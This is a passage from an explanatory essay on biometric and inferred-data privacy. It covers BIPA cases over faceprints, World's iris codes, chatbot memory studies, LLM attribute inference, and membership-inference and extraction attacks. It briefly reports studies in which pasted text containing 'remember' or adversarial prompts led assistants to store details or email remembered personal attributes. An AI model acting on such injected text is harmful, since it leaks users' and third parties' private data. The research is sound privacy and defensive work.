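| iCloud faceprint | People whose own device put a picture of them in a People album, with recent software and at least 5,000 photos or videos in iCloud, since March 2025 | 2.6 million |

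At $1,000 to $5,000 a person, the largest class alone could recover $6.5 billion to $32.5 billion. Maria's album would not bring Daniel into any of these classes, because each definition depends on a person's own device. He could belong only if his own phone had grouped pictures of him.

Apple argued early in the case that faceprints are anonymous unless a user adds a name. Rosenstengel found that definition of an identifier too narrow, according to MediaPost's *Judge Sides Against Apple In 'Faceprint' Battle*. In her 2026 certification order, quoted in Beecher Local's *Apple can’t shake huge class action over Photos face scans* (2026), she wrote that whether Apple can identify users from faceprints "alone or in combination with users' personal information" is a question for the whole class. Apple knows its customers' names and email addresses, whereas Facebook had no account for Zellmer.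 Rosenstengel's approach is also closer to what *Zellmer*'s critics want, because it allows for faceprints being combined with other data.

In August, Apple turned to encryption, arguing that the app could not have violated BIPA because the data used to group faces is fully encrypted after it leaves the device, according to *Apple battles over encryption protections for biometrics in US Photos app case* (Swift, 2026). Rosenstengel rejected this argument on 30 September. *Apple loses bid to end Illinois suit over faceprints in iPhone Photos* (Rijo, 2026) reports her holding that end-to-end encryption does not prevent Apple from controlling data it syncs to its own servers, because being able to lock, move or delete the data is enough for control.

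Rosenstengel also refused to rule for the plaintiffs, and left three questions of fact for trial, namely whether a faceprint counts as a scan of face geometry, whether it can identify someone, and whether Apple controls faceprints kept only on users' devices. *G.T. v. Samsung* makes the last question harder for the plaintiffs. A 2021 ruling in the Apple litigation had found it enough for control that users allegedly could not access or delete the faceprints, but Lee followed a line of cases that requires more. It is undisputed that Apple did not get written consent or publish a retention policy for the feature, so a finding against it on these questions could be very expensive.

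The judge did end the claims about "face crops", the small pictures that the app cuts from each photograph before computing a faceprint. She also removed the class whose claim rested only on them, evidently the iCloud class in the table. A crop is a smaller photograph, so the ruling fits BIPA's exclusion of photographs. But a person can still recognise Daniel from a crop at a glance, and anyone with a face-recognition network can turn the crop into a template.

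Here the control test is a poor measure of technical risk. If only the user's devices hold the keys, neither Apple nor a thief who copies the encrypted faceprints from its servers can compare them. It still makes sense to treat Apple as the holder for duties such as deletion, which doesn't require reading the data. It makes less sense to treat the encrypted copy as dangerous in the same way as Clearview's searchable vectors. Apple could avoid the issue by having each device compute its own faceprints from the synced photographs. This would take more processing time, but iCloud would hold only pictures, which BIPA does not regulate.

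### Face filters and voiceprints

BIPA's phrase "scan of face geometry" fits current technology badly. To put cat ears on someone in a video call, a face filter has to locate the eyes, nose and outline of the head in every frame. It literally measures geometry, though it does not need to know whose face it is. A recognition network may measure no distances and still produce a vector that distinguishes one person from millions of others. Rijo reports that the software that detects faces in the Apple case "does not map the coordinates of the face". A company could use that fact to argue that its faceprints are not scans of geometry, even though they identify people far better than a filter does.

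Courts have not settled how BIPA applies to face filters. On 20 February 2026, Judge Rosenstengel ruled against Meta that Illinois law governs a case about filters in Messenger and Messenger Kids, but she did not decide whether the filters had collected biometric identifiers. *Meta loss in US biometric privacy case in Ill. underscores facial-filter risks* (Swift, 2026) reports that Meta wanted California law to apply, which would have ended the case because the plaintiffs had sued only under BIPA. The plaintiffs say that Meta turned off the filters in Illinois and Texas in 2022.

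A similar dispute concerns Amazon's "virtual try-on" tool. Duane Morris' *Seventh Circuit Affirms Certification Of BIPA Class* reports that the appeals court let shoppers sue as a group over claims that the tool captured their facial geometry. Certification does not establish that Amazon broke the law. Amazon and Meta could argue under the *Zellmer* test that these measurements identify nobody. They could also argue that the stricter rules of the GDPR's Article 9 would not apply because identification was not their purpose.

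This result would be fair if the software discarded the measurements after each frame, but less fair if a company stored them, because Song and Shmatikov found that numbers computed for one task can often reveal identity. An exemption for filters should therefore depend on what the software keeps and on tests of what someone could infer from it, not on the feature's name.

The distinction between source and artifact also applies to voice data, since BIPA lists voiceprints but not recordings. On 29 January 2026, an Illinois state judge certified a class of users of Apple's voice assistant, Siri. *Illinois State Court Grants Certification Of BIPA Class* (Maatman, Ryan and Zmick, 2026) puts the number of Illinois Siri users in the relevant period at 2.6 to 3.9 million. Software can convert speech to text without recognising the speaker, so in cases like this it matters what the system computed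 from the recordings.

Kimery (2026), in *Meta defeats California voiceprint suit as judge finds data use authorized*, reports that the judge dismissed the case because the plaintiff had authorised the use of his voice data, while a separate BIPA case continues. A company that relies on permission does not have to prove that its voiceprints are harmless, but permission covers only the person who gave it. If Maria agrees to voice processing and Daniel speaks in the background, her consent does not cover his voice.

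### World's iris codes

World, formerly Worldcoin, was co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman. It uses a camera called the Orb to photograph people's irises and issues each person a single digital ID. Software converts the photographs into an iris code and compares it with the codes of everyone already registered, so that nobody can sign up twice. World deliberately separated the template from its source data, deleting the photographs by default and keeping the codes.

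Regulators have objected to both parts of this process. In May 2024, Hong Kong's privacy commissioner found that the project's collection of face and iris images was unnecessary and excessive, and ordered the project to stop collecting them. The commissioner also objected to the plan to keep the images for up to ten years to train AI. Deleting the images would have resolved the objection to keeping them, but would not have removed the codes.

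In December 2024, the Bavarian data protection authority, which led the EU investigation, ordered World to set up an erasure procedure that complied with the GDPR and to get explicit consent for certain processing steps. It also ordered World to delete some records it had collected without a sufficient legal basis. World appealed, arguing that its newer way of storing the codes made them anonymous.

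The newer method splits each code into secret shares held by different organisations. In a simplified version with two holders, the software generates a random bit for each bit of the code and gives it to the first holder. The second holder gets a 0 if the random bit matches the code's bit and a 1 if it doesn't. If the code's bit is 1, the holders receive either 1 and 0 or 0 and 1, with equal probability. Each holder sees only random bits, so neither can learn anything about the code alone. Together they can calculate whether a new iris matches a stored one without either seeing the complete code.

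This is much safer than a file of readable codes, because a thief would have to break into several organisations. But the system as a whole is probably not anonymous. Under the EDPB's standard described earlier, singling someone out for different treatment is enough to identify them. If Daniel registers and later returns to an Orb, the system detects that he has already registered and refuses him a second ID, even though it has neither his name nor a stored photograph.

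Erasure also conflicts with the system's purpose. If World deletes every trace of Daniel's iris code, he can register again and get a second ID. World therefore has a reason to keep something, as does an aid agency that needs to detect duplicate registrations. World could keep the shares only while an ID is in use, and accept that some people will delete their data and register again. That would weaken the guarantee of one ID per person, but it would let people remove a template they cannot change.

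## Profiles and inferred attributes

A biometric template lets a company recognise Daniel, while a profile describes him, with details such as where he lives, what he buys and whether he is ill. He may have supplied only a small part of the profile, since companies also record what he does and infer more about him.

### Four origins of the data in a profile

In 2014, Martin Abrams of the Information Accountability Foundation, a US research organisation, divided personal data into four types by origin. Suppose Daniel uses a supermarket's app:

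- Provided data is what he enters himself, such as his name and address.
- Observed data is what the app records, such as each purchase and when he made it.
- Derived data comes from simple calculations. The app might work out that nine of his last ten loaves were gluten-free. (Abrams's term is narrower than "derived artifact", which would include inferred data too.)
- Inferred data comes from reasoning about probabilities, such as the conclusion that Daniel has coeliac disease, an immune reaction to gluten.

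People usually have the most control over data they provided. The GDPR, for example, lets Daniel move data he "provided" from one company to another. EU regulators interpret "provided" to include observed data, but not derived or inferred data. He could take his purchase history to a rival supermarket, but not the conclusion about his health.

### From groceries to a diagnosis

Suppose 1% of customers have coeliac disease, and the supermarket holds three entries about Daniel. With invented figures, the calculation might look like this:

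| Entry | How much more common among people with the disease | Probability from this entry alone |
|---|---|---|
| Buys gluten-free bread every week | 20 times | 17% |
| Asked the app which cafés use a separate fryer | 10 times | 9% |
| Buys iron tablets | 3 times | 3% |

No entry proves much on its own, but together they multiply the starting odds of 1 to 99 by 20 × 10 × 3 = 600. The resulting odds are 600 to 99, a probability of 86%. Filtering medical products out of the purchase history would remove only the iron tablets and leave the probability at 67%.

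The calculation assumes that the entries are independent evidence. They probably aren't, because people who avoid gluten by choice also buy the bread and ask about fryers. If the question about fryers only doubled the odds once the supermarket knew about the bread, the result would be 55%. Daniel might also be shopping for Maria. In that case the supermarket has attributed Maria's disease to Daniel, and Maria may never have used the app.

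### User embeddings in recommender systems

A recommender system can use the same pattern without calculating a probability of disease. Many such systems give each customer and each product a vector. They predict a customer's interest in a product by multiplying the matching entries of the two vectors and adding the results, as face software does to compare two embeddings. If Daniel's vector is (0.2, 0.9) and gluten-free pasta's is (0.1, 0.8), his predicted interest is 0.74. For a beer with the vector (0.7, 0.1), it is 0.23.

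Training starts with random numbers and adjusts both sets of vectors until the predictions match what people bought. Customers with similar habits therefore end up with similar vectors. Someone who knew which of a few thousand customers had coeliac disease could train a probe to look for it in all the others, even if nobody had labelled any entry "coeliac". If Daniel asked for a copy of his profile, he would learn nothing from reading the vector.

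### Memories that chat assistants write

A chat assistant's profile of its user is easier to read because it consists of sentences. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) includes a prompt for producing one, which tells a language model to list as many attributes of the user as it can find in a conversation, with a reason and a confidence score for each. The prompt encourages low-confidence guesses and specifies stable aspects of the user, "not a one-time statement". A model following these instructions can record a remark about one bad week as a lasting trait.

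*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memory entries that ChatGPT had saved about 65 people, mostly in Europe and the US, who donated their chat histories. Users had explicitly asked for only 4% of the entries, with words such as "remember". About 28% contained personal data as the GDPR defines it, and 7% contained data from its specially protected categories, most often health. OpenAI stated in its documentation that ChatGPT would not proactively remember sensitive information. The GDPR percentages are approximate because GPT-4o labelled the entries, and its labels for these categories matched those of human annotators only 74% of the time.

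GPT-4o rated 77% of entries as stated or paraphrased from what the user had written, 14% as logical inferences and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. One user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT recorded that the user likes Nirvana. That mistake would be harmless, but the same reasoning could lead ChatGPT to record that a user has depression when the user had asked about a friend's depression.

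*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) examines 7,051 entries about 766 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. More than 95% of the entries were made without an explicit request. The paper reports health information in 41% of entries, but 62% of those entries contained background details such as age, gender or occupation.

Zaman and Hoque argue that memory turns passing symptoms into permanent traits and retains a disproportionate share of the riskiest details. Examples such as a cough and evening fever that ChatGPT recorded as something the user "experiences" support the first claim. Their counts do not support the second, since about 3.6% of both conversations and memory entries received high risk scores, and symptoms made up 16% of health disclosures in conversations but only 4% in memory.

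Memory clearly changes how long a detail lasts and how easy it is to find. A worry about a cough that would otherwise be in one of dozens of old chats appears in a short list, next to the user's age and job. These entries came from an older version of the feature. OpenAI has since introduced a background process called "dreaming", which combines information from many conversations.

### What language models infer from ordinary text

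Language models can also build a profile of an author who was not trying to describe themselves. In an early demonstration, *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 comments from 520 Reddit profiles and asked it for eight attributes, including age, location, income and relationship status. Its first guess was right 85.5% of the time. In one example, a commuter complains about waiting for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 correctly places the writer in Melbourne, where drivers make this manoeuvre.

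The answers counted as correct came from researchers who had read the same profiles, so the score measures agreement with careful human readers. It can't be used to tell how often the guesses and the readers' answers were both wrong. More recent work has compared the guesses with what people report about themselves.

For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected complete ChatGPT histories from 1,057 people in the same four countries. They removed every message that a filter flagged as declaring the writer's age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. They then asked Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, to guess three attributes from the remaining messages. The table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine how often the model is right when it assigns someone to a group with the share of that group's members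 it finds.

| Attribute | Always guessing the commonest answer | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Age bracket (four options) | 0.23 | 0.51 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Country | 0.26 | 0.86 |

Country was partly easy to infer, since a participant who wrote in Portuguese was probably from Brazil. The model inferred gender correctly about 76% of the time, which is only about 10 percentage points better than always answering "male", because 66% of the participants were men.

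The errors followed stereotypes. The model's explanations cited technical topics as evidence that someone was male, fluent English as evidence that they were American, and modern interests as evidence that they were young. It correctly identified only half of the women and about half of the Pakistanis, and it put none of the 59 people aged 45 or over in the right age bracket. A female programmer in Lahore may be harder to profile than a male one in Delhi, but a system that relies on a wrong profile will treat her according to attributes she doesn't have.

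For 212 of the Indian participants, Zaman and Garimella also had Google and YouTube histories. Chats were the best source for inferring age, education and voting preference, while searches were better for gender, religion and income. Removing personal details from one kind of record therefore does little to prevent these inferences if a company holds the others.

Conversations about mental health can reveal even more. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), a model extracted an average of nine attributes from each of 240 synthetic conversations. Its first guess was right for 75% of mental health attributes and 80% of demographic and socioeconomic ones. Real patients may reveal different things, or express them less clearly.

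Enough attributes can reveal a person's name. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, summarised the posts of 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News, removed names and other direct identifiers, and gave the summaries to an AI agent with web search. The agent correctly named 226 users and gave the wrong name for 25, for $1 to $4 per profile. These users had publicly linked their accounts to LinkedIn, so they were probably easier to find than people who want to stay hidden. Still, the low price makes such searches affordable for people who could never have hired an investigator.

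### Anonymising the text first

Staab and colleagues repeated their test after a commercial tool from Microsoft had removed names, places, dates, ages and similar details. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from 86% to 55%. Overall accuracy fell from 85% to 44% for the attributes that human readers had found easiest to infer, but only from 69% to 62% for the hardest, because the tool was not designed to remove phrases like "hook turn". *Beyond PII* (2025) reports the same weakness and adds that people who edit their own messages also fall short because the work is tedious.

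*Large Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) describes a method in which one language model acts as an attacker and guesses the writer's attributes from a text. Another model rewrites the clues behind the guesses, and the process repeats. This protected privacy better than commercial tools and kept the text more useful. But someone who uses a cloud model for this has to send it the text they want to protect.

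In *GRASP*, Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh (2026) trained a small model to rewrite text on the user's own device. During training, a copy of the model acted as an attacker, trying to guess private information from each rewrite, and the rewrite scored higher when the attacker made fewer and less confident guesses. An earlier version penalised only correct guesses, so the model learned to reword a clue just enough to mislead that attacker, while a stronger attacker could still use it. Penalising every confident guess made the model remove the clue. The final version removed more private information than rewriting with larger models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a similar or better overall balance between privacy and usefulness.

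Users can also rephrase a question so that it is no longer about them. Dash and colleagues give the example of changing "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" to "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" This works well for general questions but badly when the answer depends on the user's age, medicines or history, which is often why people share such details.

### How the law treats inferences

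In Europe, an inference about an identifiable person is generally personal data. The facts behind it can also count as sensitive data if they reveal a sensitive attribute indirectly. In Case C-184/20, decided in 2022, the EU Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required the head of a publicly funded organisation to declare his interests for publication online, including the name of his spouse or partner. The Court held that publishing the name involved specially protected data, because readers could deduce his sexual orientation from it.

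The Court applied similar reasoning in *Lindenapotheke* in 2024, holding that online orders for pharmacy-only medicines are health data even if the customer is only probably the patient. It has not said whether the same applies to groceries that can suggest an illness, such as gluten-free bread. If it does, a supermarket might need explicit consent to keep an ordinary shopping history; otherwise, judges will have to decide how strongly a purchase must suggest an illness before the stricter rules apply.

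California's privacy act lists inferences as personal information when a business uses them to create a profile of a consumer. In a 2022 opinion, state Attorney General Rob Bonta concluded that people can ask to see inferences a business has generated internally, even from public sources. The business can keep its algorithm secret but must disclose the inferences. However, the act's right to deletion covers information collected "from" the consumer, so a business can argue that it need not delete inferences it made itself.

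Other states focus on what companies do with profiles. Virginia, Colorado, Connecticut and some others let residents opt out of profiling for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as those about loans, housing or jobs. Minnesota also lets people question the result, learn the reason for it and have the decision reconsidered if it relied on incorrect data. California's regulations on automated decisions, completed in 2025, give businesses until January 2027 to offer notices and opt-outs. These rules would not usually apply when a supermarket changes which products Daniel sees, though many of the same laws let him opt out of targeted advertising.

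Colorado also regulates some inferences directly. Jennifer Dickey, a privacy lawyer writing for IAPP, gives the example of a company that infers someone's religion from location data showing a visit to a mosque. The company must get consent or delete the inference within hours. The rule is useful for momentary conclusions, such as those a navigation app might draw. But Dickey points out that a company cannot ask for consent from someone it cannot identify.

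### Reasonable inferences or harmful uses

*A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), by Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, argues that European law gives people much less control over conclusions about them than over the data they supply. Wachter and Mittelstadt propose a right against high-risk inferences, those that invade privacy or damage a reputation, or that are hard to verify but influence important decisions. Before using one, a company would have to explain why the data is an acceptable basis for it, why the inference is relevant to the decision, and how accurate and reliable the method is. The person could then challenge the result.

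If a life insurer bought the supermarket's conclusion about Daniel, it would have to justify using grocery records and disclose how often such conclusions are wrong. Even an accurate inference could be rejected because groceries are an unacceptable basis for pricing insurance. But "acceptable" has no fixed meaning, and companies would write the first version of every justification.

Solove prefers to regulate by harm and risk because a category that includes everything from which someone might infer a sensitive fact could eventually include almost all data. *Lindenapotheke* and C-184/20 illustrate this problem. Under his approach, the supermarket could use bread purchases to plan its stock with few restrictions, while the insurer would face strict ones. The insurer's duties would apply even if its inference was wrong, which is an advantage because the insurer could charge Daniel more for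 a disease he doesn't have.

In *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025) reject the premise that AI can infer "everything from everything", which they attribute to Solove and others. They describe models that learn to predict political views from the social media profiles of users who have stated their views. Developers feed in whatever data is easy to collect, without first defining what a political view is or explaining why the data should reveal one. The resulting correlations may be of little use for predicting other people's views. Engelmann and Nissenbaum would keep data categories but also consider who is sharing the information and for what purpose.

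The experiments partly support them. The model that assumed programmers were men relied on a stereotype and did poorly on people who did not fit it. But the "hook turn" inference was sound, and anyone who knew Melbourne could have made it. AI's ability to infer is uneven, which is a good reason to demand evidence of accuracy, as Wachter and Mittelstadt do, but a weaker reason to rely on categories, because an insurer can act on a guess that is 55% accurate as easily as on a better one.

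Rules based on harm are weak when people cannot see the harm, which is often the case. Grant explains in *Your Digital Doppelgänger* that US courts expect a concrete injury, but most inferences stay inside a company's systems and affect what people see or are offered. People are unlikely to sue over an offer they never knew they had missed. Regulators would therefore need the power to inspect profiles and decisions without waiting for a complaint.

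Ogbogu (2026), in *AI, Privacy, and the Hidden Architecture of Harm from Inference*, goes further and proposes auditing what models can infer, whether or not anyone stores the result. Such audits could identify a product that guesses users' health without needing to. They would be less informative about general language models, which can infer some version of nearly every attribute on the list. These models are helpful to someone with diabetes partly because they can recognise that a question concerns diabetes.

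Regulating data by category makes sense when the data states a sensitive fact, such as a diagnosis, because a company can apply that rule before anyone is harmed. For all other data, regulating the decision makes more sense, with Wachter and Mittelstadt's questions as the test. This approach also covers predictions from population patterns, which can pass the EDPB's No Inference test.

### People who never supplied any data

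Dickey describes a smart home assistant that detects that a user's spouse is coming home late and starts recommending remedies for insomnia. The spouse may never have agreed to anything. Rights of access and deletion apply in principle, but the company first has to work out whom its data describes.

Daniel has the same problem if Maria tells a chatbot about his heart condition. To answer a request from him, the company would have to search other users' stored memories for his name, work out which Daniel each one meant, and perhaps reveal what Maria had said in private. This search could harm privacy more than the original entry. It would be better for assistants not to store health details about third parties unless the user asks them to, and to limit how they use any they keep.

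### Access, correction, expiry and bans

In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) tested whether users can see and delete what assistants remember. They invented two people with 83 attributes each and worked these details into ordinary conversations with five assistants on free accounts. They deleted the chats but kept the saved memories, then compared the list of memories shown to the user with what the assistant could recall when asked about each attribute. In a separate test, they deleted both chats and memories, waited 48 hours and asked again.

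| Assistant | Attributes in the visible list | Attributes recalled when asked | Answers that still disclosed the attribute after full deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 39.8% | 71.1% | 26.7% |
| Replika | 38.6% | 48.2% | 13.4% |
| Claude | 25.3% | 25.3% | 0.6% |
| Copilot | 0% | 34.9% | 23.8% |
| Gemini | 0% | 30.1% | 0% |

Access therefore worked well for Claude but was incomplete for the others. Jarin and colleagues suggest that some memory is hidden from users. Alternatively, deleting the chats may not have fully removed them, as the last column suggests for several assistants. Either way, a user who found no health information in the list could not be sure that the assistant no longer had any.

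Gemini did not always score zero after deletion. When the conversations had included pasted text with words such as "remember", 7.9% of its answers still disclosed the attribute. Jarin and colleagues used unusual details to rule out lucky guesses, which is harder to do for attributes such as relationship status. A longer wait might also have produced lower figures.

A pasted email that contains the word "remember" can make an assistant save details that the user only wanted summarised. In one test, such text raised the share of attributes that Copilot stored from 40% to 65%. The test used only the account holder's own details, but a pasted email could just as easily contain someone else's.

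Stored memories can also reach other people. Jarin and colleagues used adversarial prompts to make Gemini send emails, and 31.9% of the attempts disclosed the targeted attribute even though it was not in the current conversation. A control on outputs would help most here. The assistant could show the user any remembered detail in a draft and ask before sending it.

A right to correction works for a wrong address, but less well for an inference. To correct the supermarket's conclusion, Daniel would have to disclose more about himself, either that he is healthy or that he buys the bread for Maria. A better right would let him have the inference deleted without proving anything about his health.

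Expiry suits facts that change. An assistant could forget a cough after a month but keep a nut allergy until the user removes it. Expiry only works if the source data expires too, or if the system records that it must not draw the same conclusion again. Otherwise the assistant can recreate the entry from an old chat, and the supermarket can recalculate its 86% from the same receipts.

Bans on particular inferences are hard to enforce inside a model. In 2023, Staab and colleagues found that models from OpenAI and Meta refused no requests to infer personal attributes, while Google's refused 10.7%. Newer models may refuse more often, but anyone can run an openly available model without such limits. A company can also obey a ban on labelling a user "coeliac" while keeping a user vector that serves the same purpose.

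A ban on using health inferences to set insurance prices would be easier to check. A regulator could request quotes for volunteers with and without coeliac disease who are otherwise similar. If those with the disease were consistently quoted higher prices, the insurer would have to explain why, whatever its profiles contained.

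## Whether model weights contain the people they were trained on

A company can usually find Daniel's profile and delete it, but it cannot do the same with what a language model learned from web pages about him, because no particular weight holds only that information. Training on each page changed billions of weights slightly, and millions of other pages changed the same weights. Researchers therefore look for traces of him from the outside, some by testing whether an attacker can tell that a record about him was in the training data, and others by testing whether the attacker can recover its text.

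### Membership inference as a game

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, define membership inference as a game:

1. A trainer draws records at random from a large pool and trains a model on them.
2. The trainer flips a coin. On heads, they pick one of the training records. On tails, they pick a record from the pool that they did not use.
3. The attacker receives that record and can query the model and draw other records from the pool.
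4. The attacker guesses heads or tails.

The simple attack described earlier, which guesses "member" when the model's error on a record is low, was right 60% of the time against an image classifier, compared with 50% for blind guessing. But it was useless for identifying members. Among the 1% of pictures with the lowest error, where the attack was most confident, it was right only 48% of the time, because a model classifies easy pictures correctly whether or not it trained on them.

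The likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), developed by Carlini and colleagues, accounts for how easy each record is to predict. Suppose a hospital has trained a model to predict heart disease. An attacker has a copy of Daniel's record and wants to know whether the hospital trained the model on it.

1. The attacker collects similar records and trains many reference models, some with Daniel's record and some without it.
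2. The attacker runs each reference model on Daniel's record and notes p, the probability it gives to the correct answer. The attacker converts p to a score, φ = log(p / (1 − p)), because these scores roughly follow a bell curve.
3. The attacker fits one bell curve to the scores from models trained with the record and another to the scores from models trained without it.
4. The attacker gets a score from the hospital's model and divides the height of the first curve at that score by the height of the second. If the ratio is above a threshold, the attacker guesses "member".

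For example, the scores might average 4 with the record and 2 without it, each with a standard deviation of 1. If the hospital's model gives the correct answer a probability of 98.9%, its score is 4.5. The ratio is then e^(−0.5²/2) / e^(−2.5²/2) = e³, so this score is about 20 times as likely if the hospital used the record as if it didn't. For an easier record, the scores might average 6 both with and without it. A score of 6 would then give a ratio of 1, which is no evidence either way, even though the model gives the correct answer a probability of 99.8%.

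At low rates of false alarms, LiRA succeeded ten times as often as earlier attacks.

### How much a positive result proves

Suppose an attack flags 10% of members and wrongly flags 0.1% of non-members. The chance that a flagged candidate is a member depends on what share of all the candidates are members. The table shows the results for 100,000 candidates.

| Share of candidates who are members | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Flags that are correct |
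|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 50 | 99% |
| 1% | 100 | 99 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 100 | 9% |

Researchers have usually tested attacks with equal numbers of members and non-members, as in the first row. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel and Sánchez (2026) tested LiRA with members making up at most 10% of candidates. They also changed two other conditions that had favoured the attacker. They trained the target models with standard techniques that stop a model from fitting its training data too closely, and made the attacker set the threshold using only the reference models.

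LiRA became much weaker, and the share of its flags that were correct often fell substantially from nearly 100%. The flagged records also changed from one training run to the next, although the ranking of records from most to least exposed was more stable. An auditor looking for the people at greatest risk should therefore combine several runs. These tests used classifiers of images and shopping records, and the target models became more accurate as well as safer.

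The low base rate protects Daniel from someone who tests everyone in his city, but not from an employer who already knows that he was a patient at the hospital and that the hospital trained on half of its patients' records. For that employer, the first row applies and a flag is 99% reliable.

### LiRA on language models

LiRA requires many reference models, so using it on language models takes a lot of compute. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models on web text to test how well LiRA works. The models had between 10 million and 1 billion weights, and most attacks used 128 reference models.

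AUC measures the attack's success. It is the chance that the attack ranks a randomly chosen member above a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. When the models trained on their data once, as is common for large language models, the AUC was between 0.547 and 0.699. Larger models were not consistently easier to attack, because they also trained on more text. When the amount of text stayed the same, the attack worked better on larger models.

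Repetition made a clear difference:

| Model | Training | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 44 million weights | All the text, once | 0.620 |
| 44 million weights | Half the text, twice | 0.744 |
| 140 million weights | After the first of ten passes | 0.573 |
| 140 million weights | After all ten passes | 0.797 |

Both versions of the smaller model processed the same total amount of text. The attack also tended to work better on longer passages and on passages seen late in training. Fine-tuning a model or an adapter with many passes over a few records is likely to expose those records more than these single-pass results suggest.

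Some earlier researchers had attacked language models with much less compute and reported an AUC of about 0.8. Many of them had used text written before a model's cutoff date as members and newer text as non-members, so their attacks could succeed by telling old text from new without detecting membership. In controlled tests, such attacks often barely beat guessing. An outsider who cannot train 128 reference models is therefore likely to do worse than Hayes and colleagues did.

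### Getting the text back

Extraction is a stricter test than membership inference because the attacker has to make the model produce the training text itself. Researchers commonly give a model the first 50 tokens of a training passage and check whether it continues with the next 50. This test is better at measuring what the model has memorised than what a stranger could learn from it, because an attacker who has the first half of a passage usually has the second half too. A more realistic attacker might type Daniel's name followed by "You can reach me at".

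Hayes and colleagues compared the two kinds of attack on the same model. Of the 1,000 passages that LiRA ranked as most likely to be members, 713 were. But the researchers could not extract any of the 713 with meaningful probability. The easiest to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. Training on these passages had changed the model's predictions enough for LiRA to detect them, but not enough to make the model likely to reproduce them. LiRA's result is also modest, because half of the passages in the pool were members. With the same error rates and a pool in which 1% were members, only about 2.4% of the passages it flagged would have been members.

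Larger models reproduce some of their training text. *LLMs Are Not Databases*, from the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a US research organisation, collects published rates. Across several open models, 0.03% to 1.4% of outputs contained training text that researchers could recover. In developers' own recent tests, models continued about 1% to 4% of training passages word for word. These percentages measure different things, since the first range is a share of outputs and the second is a share of passages that the tester already had.

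Much of the text that models reproduce from their training data either appears there many times, such as software licences and news boilerplate, or is predictable, such as addresses, phone numbers and standard contact lines. Removing duplicates from the training data can cut verbatim memorisation by a factor of ten. A model is unlikely to reproduce an ordinary private letter from Daniel that appeared online once, but it might reproduce his contact details if they are on every page of his company's website.

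### How an average can hide exposed people

An AUC of 0.6 or an extraction rate of 0.1% describes a whole dataset, not the risk to each person in it. Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical attacks. One identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else. The other is right 50.05% of the time for every person. Both have the same average accuracy, but the first exposes 1,000 people in every million, while the second is practically useless.

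Books show the same unevenness. In 2025, A. Feder Cooper and colleagues tested how well open models could reproduce published books. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 42% of the first Harry Potter novel well enough to reproduce 50-token passages at least half the time, but the models had not memorised most of the books. Similarly, a model may have memorised more about a person whose arrest made headlines on hundreds of websites than about most people.

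Even a low rate of memorization can amount to a lot of text. If a developer trained a model on 13 trillion tokens and the model could reproduce only 0.01% of them, that would still be 1.3 billion tokens, the length of more than ten thousand novels. Much of it would probably be boilerplate, but a privacy test should look specifically for text about people and report results for the most exposed people as well as the average.

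### Training with differential privacy

Differential privacy limits the exposure of every record, including the worst cases that a test might miss. In ordinary training, software calculates how each example in a batch would change the weights, averages those changes and applies the result. The private version, DP-SGD, also shrinks any example's change that exceeds a fixed limit and adds random noise to the total before averaging.

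Google used this method to train VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion weights. When it came out in September 2025, it was the largest open model trained privately from scratch. Each batch held about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens. The noise added to each weight had a standard deviation 0.61 times the largest change that one sequence could make to all the weights together. This noise helps hide any single sequence, but a pattern that appears in thousands of sequences still stands out.

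The *VaultGemma* technical report (2025) gives the guarantee for each sequence as an ε of at most 2, plus an allowance, δ, of about one in nine billion. Under the definition given earlier, an attack can flag a sequence at most about 7.4 times (e²) as often when the model trained on it as when it did not. An attack that wrongly flags 0.1% of non-members can therefore flag at most about 0.74% of members, compared with 10% in the earlier example.

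Google's team also tested extraction on about a million training passages and detected no memorisation in VaultGemma. Using the same test, they detected memorisation in every ordinary Gemma model, though less in the newer ones.

But the guarantee covers each sequence, not each person. Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain in *VaultGemma*, a post on Google's research blog, that the model has essentially not learned a fact that occurs in only one sequence, but can generally supply one that occurs in many. Copies count separately, and the training mixture included some documents up to seven times. By the earlier arithmetic, seven copies of a post about Daniel would raise his ε from 2 to 14, which allows a factor of about 1.2 million instead of 7.4. Sinha and McKenna recommend applying the guarantee to each user when developers can tell whose data is whose. A hospital can usually make that distinction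 with patient records, but a company that scrapes the web usually cannot.

### What private training costs

VaultGemma performs roughly as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) reports the percentage of claims that matched Wikipedia in encyclopedia articles written by several models. The last two rows of the table show these results, and the other rows come from Google's report.

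| Test (%) | VaultGemma, 1 billion weights | Gemma 3, 1 billion weights | GPT-2, 1.5 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| School science (ARC-Easy) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
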